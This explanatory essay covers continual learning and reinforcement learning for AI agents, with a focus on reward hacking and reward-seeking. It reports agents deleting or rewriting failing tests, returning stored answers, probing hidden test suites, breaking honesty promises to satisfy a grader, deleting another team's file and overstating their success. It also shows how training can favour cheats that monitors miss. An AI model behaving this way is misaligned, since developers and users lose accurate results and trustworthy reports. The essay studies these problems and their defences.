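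The dark-room experiment is still useful evidence about agents like ours. To handle Friday's bug, the agent needs only the rule "if it worked last time, do it again", and a frozen network can learn that rule by imitation. The experiment provides little evidence about learning that takes longer than the context can hold, because even after a thousand attempts, the transformer could use only the last few.

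### Moving Monday's lesson into the weights

Training the model on Monday's session would avoid all this. The usual worry is that the new training could make it lose old skills, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. A related problem is *loss of plasticity*, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning new things.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and pretraining have made both problems much smaller. In larger networks, updates for different tasks overlap less. Language models also go through several very different stages of training, which could not work if each stage wiped out what the model had learned in the one before.

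A harder problem is to make learning build on itself. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may improve their understanding of the old ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new field as efficiently as one might expect. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that changing the weights might help, because in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while training could form new ones.

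*Context distillation* is one way to move knowledge from the context into the weights. The model makes predictions with a note in its context, and a copy without the note learns to make the same predictions. The copy then behaves as if it had read the note. If the note is wrong, the copy learns the mistake too, and a mistake in the weights is harder to find and delete than one in a file.

This still takes a round of training for every lesson. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, is much faster. A second network reads a document and directly produces the extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, that fine-tuning would otherwise find over many steps. With the adapter added, the language model can use the document without having it in its context.

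Such adapters are small: for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical one might have about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in the layer itself. That is plenty to store a fact about a caching tool. When a participant in the discussion brought up Doc-to-LoRA, Byrnes liked the idea but did not think it was the kind of continual learning he has in mind. A later comment suggested that much larger adapters, updated repeatedly, might qualify. An adapter like this can only make changes that the second network has learned to produce, so it isn't clear that it could teach the model a way of thinking that was new to both.

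Companies already train some models on data from their use. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the researcher Khurram Javed describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this. As he understands it, the company collects data from thousands or even millions of users, then trains a model on all of it in one large batch. This protects the model's other skills because no single session has much influence. But it would also do little for our agent, because only one company has that caching tool. Javed would prefer to teach his own copy of a model something specific, without competing with 100,000 other users over what it should learn.

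Developers also train each new model partly on what they learned from the last one. A family of models can therefore learn from experience even if no individual model does, but the improvements may not arrive until the next release, which may be months away.

### Sutton and Javed's programme

Sutton and his former student Javed have founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that never stop learning. They start from the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in. They don't object to pretraining, but they think no amount of it would be enough, because something unexpected will always come up.

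Javed gives the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. This requires more than learning a new fact, because they have to replace a skill they relied on all their lives.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He proposes two main changes. The first gives every weight its own step size:

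wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢ × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, and αᵢ is that weight's step size, which determines how far it moves in response. If one weight has a step size of 0.1 and another 0.0001, the same gradient moves the first a thousand times as far. The system learns the step sizes too. Most would become tiny, so that a new example changes the few weights that need to change and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

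The second change addresses loss of plasticity. A network starts with varied random weights, which help it learn, but training gradually reduces that variety. An algorithm called *continual backprop* keeps adding a few units with new random weights, and ordinary training then determines which of them are useful. This is a small-scale version of the variation and evaluation that Sutton finds in scientific discovery.

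They also want agents to form their own abstractions and to plan with a world model learned from experience. If engineers build a simulator, they have to notice and correct its errors, but an agent that learns its own model can correct it whenever a prediction fails.

So far this is a research plan. Sutton and his colleagues published continual backprop in *Nature*, but he describes combining it well with learned step sizes as work for the next couple of years. Javed doesn't think developers could add these methods to an existing language model, because the model has to learn how to learn from the beginning. He also expects performance to get worse before it gets better. They eventually want a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, which Javed calls impossible with current technology.

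Better update rules would not settle what an agent should learn from. On Monday, the tests confirmed that clearing the cache was the right answer. Much of an agent's work has no such test, and an agent that updates its weights after every session can permanently learn bad lessons as well as good ones.

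## When the measured result is not the intended one

An agent can also learn bad behaviour from a test that looks reliable. Suppose our coding agent has to get a failing test suite to pass. It can repair the program, but it can also delete the failing tests, rewrite them to expect the wrong answer, or make the program recognise the test inputs and return stored results. If the reward is 1 whenever every test passes, all four methods receive it.

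RL reinforces intended and unintended solutions equally when they get the same reward. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts to fix a program, two repair it, one deletes the failing tests and five fail. GRPO gives the three passing attempts the same positive advantage, so deleting the tests becomes more likely along with repairing the program.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as behaviour that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way. Outcome learning corrects most mistakes because they lower the score. It does not correct a reward hack, because the hack scores highly and the score is the only measure available.

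### How a rare cheat becomes common

Suppose the bugs are near the limit of the agent's ability, so that an honest attempt passes 30% of the time. Altering the tests always passes, and the agent at first does this in 1% of its attempts. If it trains repeatedly on its own passing attempts, each round multiplies the odds of altering the tests by 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

| Rounds of training | Alters the tests | Passes | Actually repairs the bug |
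| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 49.1% | 21.8% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 86.4% | 5.8% |

The measured success rate nearly triples while the number of repaired bugs falls by four fifths. The calculation assumes that the agent gets no better at honest repairs, which is pessimistic. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, five rounds would raise the share of attempts that alter tests only from 1% to 1.7%. Cheating therefore has its biggest advantage on tasks the agent can't yet do.

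Real training seems to follow a similar rule. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics, in which the log-odds of a behaviour change in proportion to how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. After fitting one constant on a single run, the developers predicted how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. With the same constant and measurements taken before RL began, they could also predict whether a given misbehaviour would spread or die out under different reward functions. The result depended on how common the behaviour was after SFT as well as on its reward advantage. So imitation supplies the initial behaviours, including bad ones, and RL changes how common each one is.

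Developers can hide the tests from the agent, as Mohsin and colleagues did, but this is not a complete defence. The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite.

### Working for the grader

An agent can alter tests because training reinforced the habit, without any representation of what a grader is. A *reward-seeking* model, by contrast, has beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model behaves as they hoped, so ordinary tests can't identify it.

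Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two cases by changing what a model believes:

1. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. For example, the grader might favour list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users might favour ordinary loops.
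2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies then wrote code. The more the style depended on what the grader supposedly rewarded, the more reward-seeking the model.

The documents never described how AI models behave, because a model could have imitated those descriptions. The team also kept the preferences out of the prompt, although including them would have been easier, because a capable model might have recognised the prompt as a test. The second party was necessary because a model told only what the grader wanted might infer that users wanted the same thing. The team checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

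They then tested several stages of one RL run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run trained only capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later stages favoured the grader more strongly over each of the other parties. Comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little.

In another test, with more at stake than coding style, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In each set of documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

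| Stage of the RL run | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in the run and by almost 70 late in it. The late model had already broken the promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any documents. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said the company's leadership preferred a finished task.

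Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward-hack shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 result comes from a single run, and the effect may not be general. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. This shows that RL on checkable tasks need not make a model more sensitive to the grader, but the two models differ in too many ways to show what made o3 more sensitive.

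### Why variety might make it worse

Developers usually train on many kinds of task so that a model learns general skills. The same variety may favour reward-seeking.

Suppose each reinforcement makes a strategy 1% more common relative to the alternatives, and training consists of 1,000 updates. A habit that works in only one environment starts out a thousand times as common as a general strategy, which is to find out what the grader checks and satisfy it. If all the updates come from that one environment, both strategies grow equally and the habit stays a thousand times as common. If the updates are split evenly among 100 environments, the habit gets 10 reinforcements and grows by about 10%. The general strategy gets 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold, which makes it 19 times as common as the habit.

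In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In this model, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate, but with enough variety it can dominate even if it starts out very rare.

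Doing what the user wants also works across environments. Using varied environments favours the grader's preference over the user's only to the extent that the two differ in training, or if the model learns reward-seeking more easily. If they never differ in training, the rewards don't favour either one, and the difference may appear only after release.

### Very different rates of cheating

If RL inevitably produced cheating, models trained with it should all cheat at similar rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, tests agents in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same test.

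| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also counts actions other than tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

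Leading developers now generally use RL, so RL alone can't explain why scores vary almost eightyfold, or why models from the same company differ. The tracker compares finished products, so it can't show which part of their training made the difference. It might be better graders, safety training, or a different mix of tasks. The scores are also quite uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Some models may cheat less because they recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues saw this when they openly stated a grader's preference, and GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a trap and wrote the code that users preferred.

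Rates of cheating also depend heavily on the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, for instance by searching the web for a published solution. With the strictest of three prompts, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure.

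Severe cases are rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, found that agents seriously overstated their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests had been converted. A user who trusted that report would have learned of the missing test only when something broke.

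### Is imitation safer?

Imitation training avoids this problem in one respect, because it has no score whose flaws a model could learn to exploit. If 1% of the programmers in a log alter their tests, a faithful imitator will do so about 1% of the time, and more training on the same log will not raise that rate to 80%.

But the imitator will still do it 1% of the time. People skip tests, hard-code values before a deadline and describe unfinished work as finished. Imitation copies these faults along with the skill, and it includes no check on the results. The demonstrator may also be a model. If developers distil a specialist that learned to cheat during RL, the student will learn to cheat from its demonstrations. Filtering the demonstrations by their test results brings back the original problem, because a demonstration that deletes a failing test passes the filter.

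Agents also copy cheats they read about while deployed. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six leading models, that shared a record of their work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. These experiments are weak evidence about imitation as a training method, because the models' weights did not change and RL had probably shaped their readiness to cheat. But they do show that an example can spread a behaviour even when it is clearly marked as rejected.

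Outcome learning can also remove bad habits if the grade reflects them. OpenAI found that using RL to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved its models' results on a range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but the effects were much weaker on other models. Imitating honest demonstrators might have achieved some of this too, but it could not have penalised the model's own dishonest answers.

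The two methods therefore differ more in where their errors come from than in how safe they are. An imitator's faults come mainly from its demonstrators, and developers can look for them in the data before training starts. Outcome learning can turn a fault nobody noticed into the agent's usual behaviour, and developers may see only a rising score.

### Results that come late, rarely or not at all

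Even a score that measures the intended result may give an agent little to learn from. Suppose our agent takes 130 turns to repair a bug and receives a reward of 1 at the end. At turn 12 it makes a harmful edit, which it reverses at turn 40. The simplest form of RL reinforces every turn equally, including the harmful edit. The *credit-assignment problem* is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for a result.

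With enough attempts, the errors average out, because harmful edits appear more often in runs that fail. But small effects can take many attempts to detect. If a choice at turn 12 raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%, about nine runs with each option will usually reveal the difference. If the increase is only from 50% to 52%, it takes about 5,000 runs with each option for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

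*Sparse rewards*, which are zero for almost every attempt, make this harder because in most groups every attempt scores zero, so GRPO has no differences in reward to use. Developers can reward partial progress, for example by giving a fraction of a point for each passing test. The agent then gets feedback sooner, but the reward no longer measures only whether it completed the task. If 38 of 40 tests pass before the agent starts work, it can get 95% of the reward by doing nothing.

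Delayed results are another problem. A clumsy design may pass every test today and cause the team weeks of extra work next year, long after training on that attempt has ended. Within a run, many RL methods *discount* later rewards, multiplying a reward by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its value. Discounting makes learning more stable, but it gives the agent little incentive to avoid distant harm. A value function can help, but only if it has learned from enough eventual results to be accurate.

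Much valuable work has no trustworthy verifier. No program can determine whether a strategy memo is wise or an explanation is clear. Developers can use human ratings or another model's judgement instead, but training then favours whatever convinces the judge.

An imperfect verifier can mislead even an agent that never cheats. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct repair and 5% of wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, 95% of the repairs it gets rewarded for are correct. On harder bugs, where the agent is right 1% of the time, only 17% of the rewarded repairs are correct. A verifier that works well on easy tasks may therefore be useless when the tasks get harder.

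### Grading how the agent got there

*Process-level grading* scores the steps of an attempt as well as, or instead of, its final result. A reviewer might approve the turn where the agent finds the cause of a bug and mark down the turn where it edits a test. This makes credit assignment easier because each grade applies to a particular action. It can also provide feedback on failed attempts and distinguish between attempts with the same final score. On-policy distillation also gives detailed feedback, but it doesn't check whether a step is right.

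Judging each step takes more labour, since a 130-turn attempt needs up to 130 judgements instead of one. Judging a step in the middle may also require as much skill as taking it. A reviewer may mark down a valid method because it looks strange, and an agent trained on such grades would find it harder to outperform the people who gave them.

An agent can also learn to cheat in ways that its judge misses. Hu and colleagues discuss monitors, which may be language models or simple keyword detectors, that check an agent's attempts and flag suspected cheating so that training can penalise it. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attempts that delete tests but only 10% of those that secretly return stored answers. A flagged attempt gets no reward, and an unflagged cheat gets 1. Deleting tests then averages 0.1, less than the 0.3 for an honest attempt, so the penalty discourages it. Returning stored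 answers averages 0.9, so training will favour that cheat, and the monitor will flag fewer attempts as it becomes more common.

Hu and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which confines what the model learns from attempts flagged by the monitor to a separate set of weights, instead of penalising those attempts. The developers remove these weights after training. In their experiments, this prevented cheating while the model still learned the intended task, and it could also prevent cheats that the monitor could not detect. They tested only small models and simple monitors, and cheating by a leading model may be harder to isolate.

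### Staying close to the starting model

Another common safeguard limits how far RL can move a model from the one that imitation produced. Training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

where KL is the divergence used earlier to measure forgetting, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the agent chooses between strategies with fixed average rewards, the best policy gives each strategy a probability proportional to

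(its starting probability) × e^(average reward / β)

The next table applies this to the agent that alters its tests in 1% of attempts and passes 30% of the time when it works honestly.

| β | Share of attempts that alter the tests |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% |
| 0.2 | 25.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% |

A strong penalty keeps cheating rare. It also helps when a grader is reliable only for familiar kinds of answer, because it discourages strange ones the grader was never tested on. And it limits the loss of old skills and of variety.

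The formula, however, contains only a strategy's starting probability and its reward. If the 1% strategy were a new bug-repair method that always worked, the penalty would limit it by the same amount. Developers who weaken the penalty to let the agent surpass its demonstrators also weaken the protection against cheating, unless they improve the grader. Calculating the penalty may also require keeping a copy of the starting model running throughout training.

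The penalty also does not improve the starting model. If the agent had learned from its demonstrations to alter tests in 20% of attempts, it would end up altering them in about a third of attempts even with β = 1.
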